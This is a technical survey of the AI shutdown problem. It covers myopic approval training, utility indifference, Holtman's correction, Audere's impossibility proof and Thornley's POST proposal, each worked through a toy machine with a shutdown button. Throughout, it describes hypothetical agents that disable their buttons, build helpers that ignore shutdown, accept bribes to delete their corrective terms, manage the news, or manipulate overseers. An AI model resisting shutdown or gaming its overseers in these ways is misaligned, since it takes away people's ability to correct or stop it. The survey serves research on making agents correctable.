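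The approval scores in Camera Dropbox came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. Real overseers have no such value function. Heath replaced these scores with the output of two learned classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other cheating. The best run had no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

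### When an outer loop restores the long view

Setting the discount to 0 does not guarantee a myopic learner. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had shown this years before MONA with a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on that move and the present one:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
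|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present step's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test because it is giving up present reward for future reward.

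A standard learning algorithm with a discount of 0 passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains several learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still had a discount of 0. The selection step compared learners by their reward at the end of an interval, when those that had been cooperating were benefiting from their own earlier moves. Learners failed more often with larger populations and shorter intervals.

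The same thing could happen in the button example. Suppose a developer trains many machines with a discount of 0 and keeps copying those that make the most items at step 4. A machine that disabled its button makes 1 item at that step, while one that chose Work makes half an item on average, so the developer would be selecting machines with disabled buttons.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs with a discount of 0, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeats its previous move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. This makes cooperation look better than it is at any single step.

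Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefits of its sacrifices. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most cases, but cooperation stayed as high as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The experiments used very simple agents with no off switch, but they show that a claim that an agent is myopic has to cover the whole process that produces it, including any choice among finished versions.

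### Long-term aims that enter through approval

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that long-term incentives return when an overseer judges actions by their likely consequences. In an example Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. If the imagined book persuades the overseer, or looks likely to sell, the first paragraph gets high approval, and training reinforces a long-term plan to manipulate the reader.

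In the limit, the choice between approval and reward makes no difference. If the approval for each action equals the best return obtainable after it, a MONA agent behaves exactly like an ordinary optimal agent, as Farquhar and colleagues prove. In the button example, such an overseer would score Disable at 3 and Work at 2.5 in total, and the machine would disable the button at a discount of 0. The converse also holds for a fixed environment. Any approval function M gives the same optimal actions as an ordinary agent maximising the reward

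R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The two kinds of agent come apart if an action can corrupt the scores given later, because only the far-sighted agent gains from corrupting them.

Lindner conceded to Filan that a policy with bad long-term plans can be optimal under myopic training, but said that training is much less likely to find one. This is because each step that prepares for a later cheat must immediately earn at least as much approval as honest work, and such steps usually look strange to a person. Filan gave the example of an AI that makes chemicals and happens to discover a mildly intoxicating one. The overseer imagines feeling good and approving of the result, so approves now, and each slightly stronger chemical then earns a little more approval. Lindner could give no reason why this would not happen in the example, but said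 that the reward for the outcome had leaked into the approval.

Filan attributed the danger to an overseer who knows a moderate amount. Suppose the overseer in the button example increases each action's immediate reward by the number of later items the action seems likely to produce, excluding items that depend on the button being disabled. Working then gets its immediate reward of 1 plus 1.5 for likely later items, or 2.5 in total.

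| What the overseer foresees about Disable | Approval for Disable | Total for Disable | Total for Work | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the extra items nor the dead button | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | Work |
| The extra items but not the dead button | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | Disable |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | Work |

Lindner thinks the middle case is unlikely when a person imagines how a plan will unfold, but agrees that it could arise with a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high score, without mentioning that nobody wanted the score achieved that way.

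Such a leak occurred in the loan environment. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary, the MONA agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. They recommend basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on what happened when the agent carried it out. The safest and most restrictive version they describe approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally.

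### The cost in performance

An overseer who must judge actions in advance cannot reward a good idea that nobody recognises as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to top players. A MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning that move. Because of this limitation, the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for much more capable ones whose strategies people can no longer check.

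Myopic training may reduce performance moderately, because people often recognise a good plan that they could not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value of continuing with an expert's policy, an ideal MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert. Lindner expects agents trained this way to become much better researchers than their overseers, since judging a research proposal is easier than devising one. Filan suggested a direct test: training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur-level player and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Filan thought a graduate student could do it, and Lindner agreed that such programs are no longer very hard to train. Neither knew of a result from such a test. Lindner's priority was a demonstration on realistic tasks, which the original project had attempted without success.

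### Whether a myopic agent stays myopic

In *Partial Agency*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski treats myopia and respect for an off button as examples of an agent pursuing its goal through some channels of influence and neglecting others. Demski had long assumed that such restraint would not last, because an agent that uses every channel gets more of what it wants. But the essay argues that ordinary learning produces restraint by default.

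The argument concerns a network that could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next question much easier. Training on the first question weakens the parts of the network that gave the worse answer. Training on the second strengthens the parts that answered it well, whether or not they had made it easier. Training therefore tends to remove this sacrifice of the first answer, unless the same parts both make it and benefit from it. This fits the results of Krueger and colleagues, because population-based training copies a successful learner whole, so the part that made the sacrifice is kept along with the part that benefited.

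Demski adds that the argument offers little protection against a network that has learned to plan for itself, because such a network could give myopic answers throughout training while its own goals extended much further. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a related conclusion in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith thinks that training for long-term goals makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely, even if the episodes are short. MONA involves this kind of training whenever the overseer approves of steps in a long plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method only removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, and does not rule out an agent that cheats for its own reasons.

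*Open Problems in Myopia* describes how a myopic agent could still work for other versions of itself. A deployed agent might reason that it would not exist unless agents like it deferred to the values of earlier versions, and so defer to them, especially if it gives up little reward by doing so. This requires an agent that treats its choice as evidence of what its other versions do, or as determining what they do. An agent that considers only what its present action will cause has no reason to defer. A discount factor of 0 may therefore not prevent this cooperation unless the agent also has a suitable decision theory.

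## Utility indifference: compensating the agent for shutdown

An agent that cares about later steps resists shutdown because it expects to lose utility. Its designers could compensate it for this loss. A fixed reward for being off works only while the agent's prospects stay the same, which is why the range of safe values was so narrow. *Utility indifference* recalculates the compensation as those prospects change, so the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

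*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) illustrates the idea with an AI whose controllers are ready to blow it up. An AI that meant to turn against them would normally take control of the detonator first. If being blown up were worth as much to it as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so. The controllers could make it indifferent in this way without understanding the rest of its goals.

### The three-step model

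The model of Soares and colleagues has three steps: a first action a₁, an observation o of whether anyone has pressed the button, and a second action a₂, which may be to shut down. Pressing the button doesn't cut the power, so the agent shuts down only if its utility function makes that the best choice.

The programmers have two utility functions. U_N describes the normal task and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function U(a₁, o, a₂) that meets Thornley's three conditions, with U_N as the agent's goal before anyone presses the shutdown button. The combined function should also make the agent build only agents that obey the button.

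The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S assigns utility h to shutting down and less to anything else. After a press, the agent always shuts down, whatever the size of h. At step 1, however, it compares h with what it could get from U_N. If h is too low, the agent will give up some task utility to make a press less likely, by the inequality given earlier for penalties. If h is too high, it will give up some task utility to make a press more likely. This happens when δ(h − v) > qχ, which is the same inequality with v and h exchanged, and where δ is now the increase in the probability of a press.

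If h equals the best utility the agent can get without a button press, the agent has no motive to cause or prevent the press. This holds only until something changes that best utility, such as a lottery win or a setback.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues therefore add a term f(a₁) that adjusts the payment to the agent's expectations:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,
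U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press. The second term subtracts the utility it expects to get from U_S, so that it doesn't gain from a press.

When the agent chooses a₂, f(a₁) is already settled and adds the same amount to every option. The agent therefore does whatever U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down. To see how it chooses a₁, take the expected utility if somebody presses:

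E[U | press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The expected utility if nobody presses is also E[U_N | no press; a₁], by definition. Since the two are equal, the probability of a press drops out, and

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. It won't give up any task utility to change the probability of a press.

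In the button example, let U_N count items and let U_S be 1 if the machine shuts down after a press. If nobody presses the button, Work yields 4 and Disable yields 3. If the machine works and the operator presses the button, the machine receives 1 from U_S plus compensation f(Work) = 4 − 1 = 3, which again totals 4. The machine therefore chooses Work over Disable.

We have to assume that the action Press sometimes fails, because otherwise "no press" has a probability of 0 and the conditional expectation is undefined. If Press fails once in a hundred times, the machine goes on to make three items in that case, so Press is worth 3.

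The correction also adapts to changes in productivity, which a fixed reward for being off could not do:

| Items per step from step 2 | f(Work) | Work | Disable | Press, if it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Working beats tampering by one item, the one the agent loses by tampering. This holds for any task length and any probability that the operator presses the button, as long as a press isn't certain. If tampering lost the agent nothing, all three actions would tie.

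No fixed function of states or histories can do the same. In all three rows, a machine that works and is then shut down has the same history and ends in the same state, switched off with one item made. Yet its utility is 4, 7 or 1.6, depending on what it expected to make in a branch that never occurred. The designers therefore have to derive U anew from the agent's probabilities in each environment. Because U changes with the environment, indifference avoids the difficulty in Turner's correction environment, where one ranking of final states had to serve every situation.

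### Managing the news

An agent that acts as if nobody will press the button behaves strangely when it can link the button to other events. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if tails. The agent can watch the toss or build a small arm that presses the button on tails.

Watching is worth 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. It does so without any false belief about the coin, because the correction term raises its utility to 10 when the coin lands tails and the arm shuts it down.

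Soares and colleagues compare this with the philosopher David Lewis's criticism that evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for, leads to "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it got bad news, so that the programmers would press the button. If the programmers tended to shut the agent down after what it considered good news, it would have a reason to change them.

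Replacing the correction term with fixed weights doesn't solve this. Arbital's *Utility indifference* considers an agent that maximises

0.75 · E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 · E[U_S | press; a],

whatever the true probability of a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Given no press, the Earth is now safe, so the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

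Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a causal version, in which the agent considers what would happen if something outside set the button to "pressed" or "not pressed". Setting the button this way doesn't affect the coin, so the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching. Their rule weights the two cases by the probability of a press under the chosen action. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might still misbehave, because it ignores real correlations and could assign almost no probability to the actual world.

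### Bad bets and disobedient successors

The correction term also makes the agent accept absurd bets. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, imagines an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible a year from now. The agent can bet on whether it will be shut down, and the bet stays in a sealed container for 364 days so that the bet cannot affect the button. The agent will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is almost certain, because it considers only the case where nobody presses the button.

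Utility indifference fails more seriously when the agent builds other agents or machines. Soares and colleagues describe a construction project in which the agent writes the software for heavy machinery. The agent could make the machinery stop when somebody presses the shutdown button, but it won't if doing so would reduce its expected utility even slightly.

Suppose the machine in the button example can build one of two helpers at step 1. If nobody presses the button, total output is 4 items with an obedient helper and 4.1 with a helper that ignores the button. Let U_S be 1 if everything stops after a press and −1,000 if a helper carries on.

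| Helper | U_S after a press | f | Total after a press | Total without a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ignores the button | −1,000 | 1,004.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The machine builds the disobedient helper to gain a tenth of an item. Making the penalty larger doesn't help, because f grows by the same amount. Soares and colleagues consider this harder to fix than managing the news, since cancelling the effect of U_S is central to the method. They also see a conflict between two of their aims, because an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser before the button is pressed cannot also spend resources on preserving its shutdown behaviour. The fixed-weight rule does better here, because U_S always counts for a quarter of the total.

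### Compensation based on the history so far

Managing the news is possible because f depends only on the first action, so the payment after tails is an average that includes heads. Armstrong's original version avoids this. It groups all possible worlds with the same history up to the event, then equalises the expected utility of the two outcomes within each group. Worlds where the coin has landed tails are compared only with each other, and in them going on is worth 0. The arm is then worth 5, as long as the arm sometimes fails. If it never fails, the calculation divides zero by zero. Armstrong recommends an event whose probability stays constant, such as a quantum measurement.

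Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a version for an agent that changes from one reward R to another reward R′ at time t. They call the aim *seamless transition*. Just after the change, the agent receives

C = V\*(R, h) − V(R′, h),

where h is the history so far, V\*(R, h) is the best it could expect by continuing with R, and V(R′, h) is what it expects to earn from R′. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R until the change and optimally for R′ afterwards. But they also note that it would lose nothing by deleting the compensation scheme. They suggest multiplying the second term by a number slightly below 1 to make the scheme more stable.

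Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, extends the approach to a button that people may press at any time. The test case is a simulated car factory. Petrol cars are worth 2 each before a press and −2 afterwards, while electric cars are always worth 1. People will press the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without any correction, it lobbies for delay. Holtman's correction pays the agent

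f_c(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

when somebody presses the button in state x. V_N is the value of continuing with the normal reward from that state, and V_S is the value of pursuing the reward that applies after a press. The agent goes on to earn V_S, so its total is V_N. With this correction the agent did not lobby at any of the five strengths of lobbying power that Holtman compared.

The formula from Soares and colleagues did worse in the same factory. The agent foresaw the press with certainty, so "no press" had probability 0 and the correction was undefined. When Holtman replaced the undefined terms with 0, the lobbying returned. Holtman then removed the conditions about the button but still calculated the correction from one step before the press. An agent with strong lobbying power now lobbied for an early press. The nine petrol cars it made while lobbying counted as 2 each in one term and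 −2 each in the other. The difference gave the agent a bonus of 36, and discounting made that bonus worth more if it came sooner.

Holtman also tested a version of the coin and the arm. The agent could gamble on making either 20 cars or none, and an arm pressed the button if the agent lost. The agent based on the original formula gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. Holtman's agent refused to gamble when its chance was below 50%. Above 50% it gambled, even though the arm would press the button if it lost, because it had no reason to care whether the button was pressed.

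In the button example, Holtman's correction also removes the need for Press to fail sometimes. After Press, continuing with the normal reward would be worth 3, so the machine receives 3.

### What Holtman's agent will and won't protect

Holtman's agent has a reason to preserve its shutdown goal. The subtracted term V_S is the value an agent would get with that goal intact. If the agent damages the goal, it gets less value after a button press but still has the full V_S subtracted, so its total is lower. Holtman attributes part of the earlier negative result to a model in which nothing could change the agent's utility function.

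This protection doesn't cover equipment. If tools needed after a button press stop working, an agent with the intact goal would also earn less, so the loss cancels out as before. In one simulation, something was going to disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent let it happen even though preventing it would have meant making only one fewer car. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for each step in which V_S is below a threshold. Because the penalty also applies in the imagined continuation, it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With the penalty, the agent made the repair and stopped building assembly lines that would keep making petrol cars after a press. It would still have no reason to make an engine factory stoppable, because the reward after a press counts only finished cars.

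Three other weaknesses remain:

- **Side effects.** If disabling or pressing the button happens to raise production by 1%, the agent does one or the other. Holtman recommends making any interference with the button physically expensive.
- **Bribes.** The agent accepted an offer of six petrol cars to delete its own correction term. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the bribe had to exceed 5,000 cars.
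- **Virtual self-sabotage.** Because the correction subtracts V_S, the agent gains if that number is low. It can build a device that sabotages any agent whose reward function is exactly the one used to calculate V_S. The real agent has a different, combined function, so the device only ever operates inside the calculation. Holtman removes this incentive by calculating both values for an agent that carries the combined function.

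Compensating the agent at the button also ignores what it loses in getting there. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines a version in which the reward for shutting down equals what the agent expects once it has reached the button state. The agent may still avoid that state. Suppose the operator can press the button only during an inspection, and each inspection loses the machine half an item. The press itself loses it nothing more, but the machine will give up as much as half an item to avoid an inspection. Carey suggests setting the shutdown reward equal to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

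Holtman says the design settles the main points Soares and colleagues left open. Hudson, writing later, still finds no goals in the existing literature that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

### Making the event impossible to influence

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe methods that don't compensate the agent at all. Their example is a robot at a concert venue where half the guests are old enough to drink. Judging a guest's age by appearance gives the right answer two times out of three. At the door, the robot can give a guest a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, which loses it 1. Staff check 1% of guests, correct any mistakes, and fine the robot 1 for each. Later, at the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

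The robot gives everybody a wristband because that earns it 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance at the door. The wristband was supposed to show whom to serve, just as a button is supposed to show when to stop, and in both cases the agent gains by controlling the signal.

One solution, the *policy counterfactual*, replaces "the guest has a wristband" with "the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification". The robot cannot influence this, and it now gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough. The equivalent for shutdown would be to ask whether the operator would have pressed the button if the machine had followed some default policy. But then an actual press would not itself control the machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method is unsuitable if people want to use the event, here the button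 press, to control the agent.

Their *causal counterfactual* makes the robot's behavior depend on the actual wristband. The robot's reward for serving drinks counts only for guests whom the staff happen to check. The robot can't predict or influence whom they check, so it treats every guest as if the staff were about to check them. Once it is certain whether a guest has a wristband, the robot serves accordingly.

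A third method, *effective disbelief*, gives the same utility to every history in which some event happens. If the agent can't influence the event, it behaves exactly as if the event were impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent would bet against the event at any odds. Audere treats such behavior as a defect, but here it is the purpose of the design.

### Northland and Southland

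Audere proved that some defect of this kind is unavoidable. The proof concerns an agent with a utility function U that should be indifferent to some event, and it uses two conditions:

- *Weak indifference*: if action A has higher expected utility than B given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A.
- *Sane pure bets*: if A and B make the event equally likely and A has higher expected utility, the agent prefers A.

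An agent that violates the first condition may accept a loss to change the probability of the event, while one that violates the second turns down good bets that don't affect that probability.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a pacifist who will probably persuade the country he visits to surrender, which reduces its chance of winning to 10%. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. A winning bet pays 1.

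| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The last column follows from the others. In the second row, for example, 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8. Call the four actions NN, NS, SS and SN, with the destination first. The two conditions then require the following preferences:

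1. NS over NN, by sane pure bets. Both give Northland a 10% chance, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
2. SS over NS, by weak indifference. SS is better by 0.1 whoever wins.
3. SN over SS, by sane pure bets. Both give Northland a 90% chance, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
4. NN over SN, by weak indifference. NN is better by 0.1 whoever wins.

The agent's preferences are circular, so whatever it chooses, it prefers another option. Audere notes that one can construct a similar problem for any utility function that doesn't value all outcomes equally. Every design must therefore violate at least one of the conditions in some situation.

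Suppose a Northland victory stands for "no press". The agent of Soares and colleagues considers only the third column and chooses NN, which has an expected utility of 0.1. It satisfies weak indifference but not sane pure bets. Holtman's agent counts both columns, because the state from which it imagines continuing includes the fact that somebody pressed the button. It would therefore refuse Audere's paperclip bet, but it would also choose NS or SN, changing the probability of a press to win a bet.

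The same thing can happen in the button example. If a bystander promises three items if the button is pressed, Holtman's correction makes Press worth 3 + 3 = 6 and Work worth 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, so the machine presses its own button. Under Soares and colleagues' correction, the promise has no effect, and the machine chooses Work.

Holtman's agent also violates sane pure bets when the stakes depend on its work after a button press. In one simulation, it spent step 6 improving its petrol car line, although it knew that people would press the button at the end of that step and that it would never use the improvement.

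| Design | Weak indifference | Sane pure bets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser of U | Given up | Kept |
| Correction term of Soares and colleagues | Kept | Given up |
| Effective disbelief, for an event the agent can't influence | Kept | Given up |
| Holtman's correction, or a seamless transition triggered by a press | Given up | Given up for stakes that depend on later work |
| Policy counterfactual | Kept for the hypothetical press | Kept for the hypothetical press |

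The policy counterfactual can keep both conditions because no action changes the probability of the hypothetical press. When that probability is fixed, an action that is better both with and without the press is also better on average, so the conditions never conflict. The drawback is that pressing the real button does not control the agent.

It is debatable whether an agent should satisfy either condition. One commenter on the proof imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence slowly through careful studies or faster with a virus that also made people love the AI. If neither plan carries any real risk of shutdown, the sane pure bets condition requires the agent to prefer the virus. Another commenter didn't want an AI planning to secure good outcomes for itself after someone presses the button. Audere replied that an AI ignoring those outcomes would bet a million dollars against one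 cent that nobody would press it.

I think both conditions are necessary in practice, though a design could violate the sane pure bets condition fairly safely if nobody could offer the agent large bets on its own shutdown. Investments are harder to keep away from the agent, because any long project is partly a bet that it will stay in operation.

An attitude other than indifference could also stop an agent from interfering with its button. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* observes that an agent should never spend resources to cause or prevent a press. An agent that follows this rule may be indifferent between the two outcomes, or it may have no preference between them at all.

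## Preferences only between histories of equal length

An agent with no preference between shutting down early and continuing to run has no motive to interfere with its shutdown button. Utility indifference removes the preference by giving both options exactly the same value. An agent could also lack a preference because it does not compare histories of different lengths at all. Thornley's theorems on the shutdown problem show why exact equality is fragile and which assumption an agent would have to violate to lack a preference without it.

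### Thornley's theorem

The main theorem concerns the choice between Leave, Prevent and Cause described earlier, which Thornley calls a *shutdown-influencing state*. The three actions differ only in how likely they make a button press, so tampering is free. The theorem has six premises, several of which concern *lotteries*, or probability distributions over histories:

- *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries it could choose.
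- *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, after each action and in each state that might result, and judges its present actions by these predictions.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* The agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it does not care how much of the probability goes to each.
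- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers to move probability from Y to X.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects if the button is not pressed to its prospects if it is will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably choose Cause. In the proof, the two indifference premises make the agent's own treatment of the button irrelevant, so all three actions are mixtures of the same two prospects. By Better Chances, the agent then chooses the action that makes its preferred prospect most likely. If tampering carried no penalty in the button example, Disable would be worth 4, Work 2.5 and Press 1, so the machine would disable the button.

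The theorem does not apply to an agent that lacks a preference between the two prospects. Thornley's next theorem makes such agents look rare by adding *Completeness*, the condition that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in a short history or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between a short history and a long one, it must prefer any better long history to that short one, and prefer the short one to any worse long history. Each of the six short histories can therefore be matched with at most one long history, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs.

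Making an agent give something up in order to tamper does not solve the problem if the agent is patient. Thornley's example is an agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. If it also regards shutting down as no better than carrying on and discovering nothing, it will give up the same 50 facts to prevent a shutdown, and a more patient agent will give up more.

Each design covered so far violates a condition of these theorems. A penalty on tampering violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley points out that the correction term in utility indifference violates Option Set Independence. A myopic agent lacks the patience that the argument about costs requires.

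### Caring about what the agent did to the button

Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation lets the agent's preferences depend on whether anyone pressed the button and on everything that followed, but not on whether the agent tried to affect the press. When tampering doesn't reduce output, a machine that works undisturbed and a machine that disables its button both make four items, and this premise requires the agent to be indifferent between the two histories.

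Designers would naturally want to train an agent that violates this premise because it dislikes tampering. Thornley doubts that they could be confident they had succeeded. An agent punished in training for blocking the button may learn to avoid only blocking, and still use decoy buttons, threats or misleading arguments. Its aversion could also be too weak, preventing tampering throughout training but not when the agent later meets an unusually good opportunity.

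Thorstad objects that the theorem omits the important case in which a person asks the agent to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, yet drop it when its owner says so. Thorstad therefore adds a stage to the model in which a person may request shutdown before the agent acts. The request changes the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on could end in catastrophe. It also changes the histories the agent compares. An agent that cares about people's wishes may violate the premise by being indifferent to tampering when nobody has asked it to stop, but preferring to comply with a request rather than defy it.

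The theorem still holds after the change in beliefs, but the choice that follows from it can reverse, because an agent that comes to prefer being off will now choose Cause. Whether this happens depends on the agent's goals. In the button example, the only bad news about items that a request gives the machine is that a press has become more likely. If the request raises the probability of a press from 1/4 to 1/2, the machine switches from leaving the button alone to disabling it.

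The change in histories gives a better reason to doubt the premise, but that reason applies only after somebody has made a request. The machine in the button example acts at step 1, before the operator does anything, and an agent averse to defying requests might still arrange never to receive one. Thorstad could reply that an agent that really respected people's wishes would not do this. Such an agent would need the general aversion that Thornley doubts designers can verify.

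Thorstad mainly objects to using the theorem to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that objection succeeds. The theorem gives no evidence that real agents will care so little about people's wishes that they ignore an emphatic warning, and failing to do everything people want is a much smaller fault. But a designer who wants to be sure in advance that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone still needs at least one of the theorem's premises to be reliably false of that agent.

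### Dropping comparisons between lengths

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up Completeness by training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, but no preference between any two histories of different lengths. A history's length is the number of steps before shutdown, so the machine in the button example has a history of length 1 if it is off from step 2.

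The domain is still the set of whole histories, but the agent has a separate ranking for each length and no preferences between histories of different lengths. Designers don't have to get the rankings right for POST to hold. An agent that wants only paperclips can satisfy it, and so can one that wants only to fill its user's bank account.

On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Lacking a preference can mean indifference or a *preferential gap*, and slightly improving one option can distinguish them. Suppose the machine has no preference between making one item in a history of length 1 and making three in a history of length 4. If the three items are raised to four, an indifferent machine must prefer the longer history, while a machine with a preferential gap may still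 choose at random. A POST agent would choose at random even if the longer history contained a million items.

No single utility function can represent this pattern, because the short history would need the same utility as both the long history with three items and the long history with four, even though four items are better than three. People's preferences have smaller gaps of this kind. Thornley's example is a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint.

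Incomplete preferences may leave an agent open to exploitation. The agent could swap a long history with four items for a short one with one item, then swap that for a long history with three. It would have no preference against either trade, but it would end up with one item fewer than it started with. Some researchers expect an agent to notice this risk and complete its preferences. Thornley answers that it can protect itself just as well by making a plan and sticking to it, for example by never accepting a history worse than one it has already turned down.

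### From POST to Neutrality+

POST covers choices between histories, but a deployed agent chooses between lotteries. If POST agents simply picked at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, the proposal would fail. Thornley therefore adds further conditions:

| Starting point | Extra conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| POST | Negative Dominance, Acyclicity, Non-Arbitrariness | Preferences only between same-length lotteries |
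| Preferences only between same-length lotteries | If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts | *Neutrality*: the agent never pays to move probability between lengths |
| Neutrality | Maximality, Resisting Shutdown is Costly | The agent does not resist shutdown |
| Neutrality | Transitivity, a weak independence condition, the four classical axioms within each length, and a common scale for all lengths | *Neutrality+*: the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the lengths |

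Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give positive probability to exactly the same set of lengths. Under Negative Dominance, an agent can prefer one lottery to another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Under POST, no outcome is better than one of a different length, so the agent has no preference between lotteries with no lengths in common.

The argument for Neutrality relies mainly on the condition If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Thornley illustrates it with an ice cream shop that chooses a customer's free flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer who has no preference among the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. More exactly, Neutrality requires the agent to choose X over Y if they are same-length lotteries,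 X is at least as good as Y given each possible length, and X is better given at least one.

The original button example does not meet these conditions. Disable always leads to length 4 and Press always leads to length 1, while Work can lead to either. No two of the actions are same-length lotteries, so a POST agent would choose among all three at random. Thornley argues that competent agents never face such choices, because they never give a possible length a probability of exactly zero. An agent that did so could not revise that probability on any evidence, and would accept a bet against that length on any terms.

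Now let Disable and Press each fail one time in a hundred, with the opposite result for the button:

| Action | Items if length is 1 | Items if length is 4 | Probability of length 4 | Expected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
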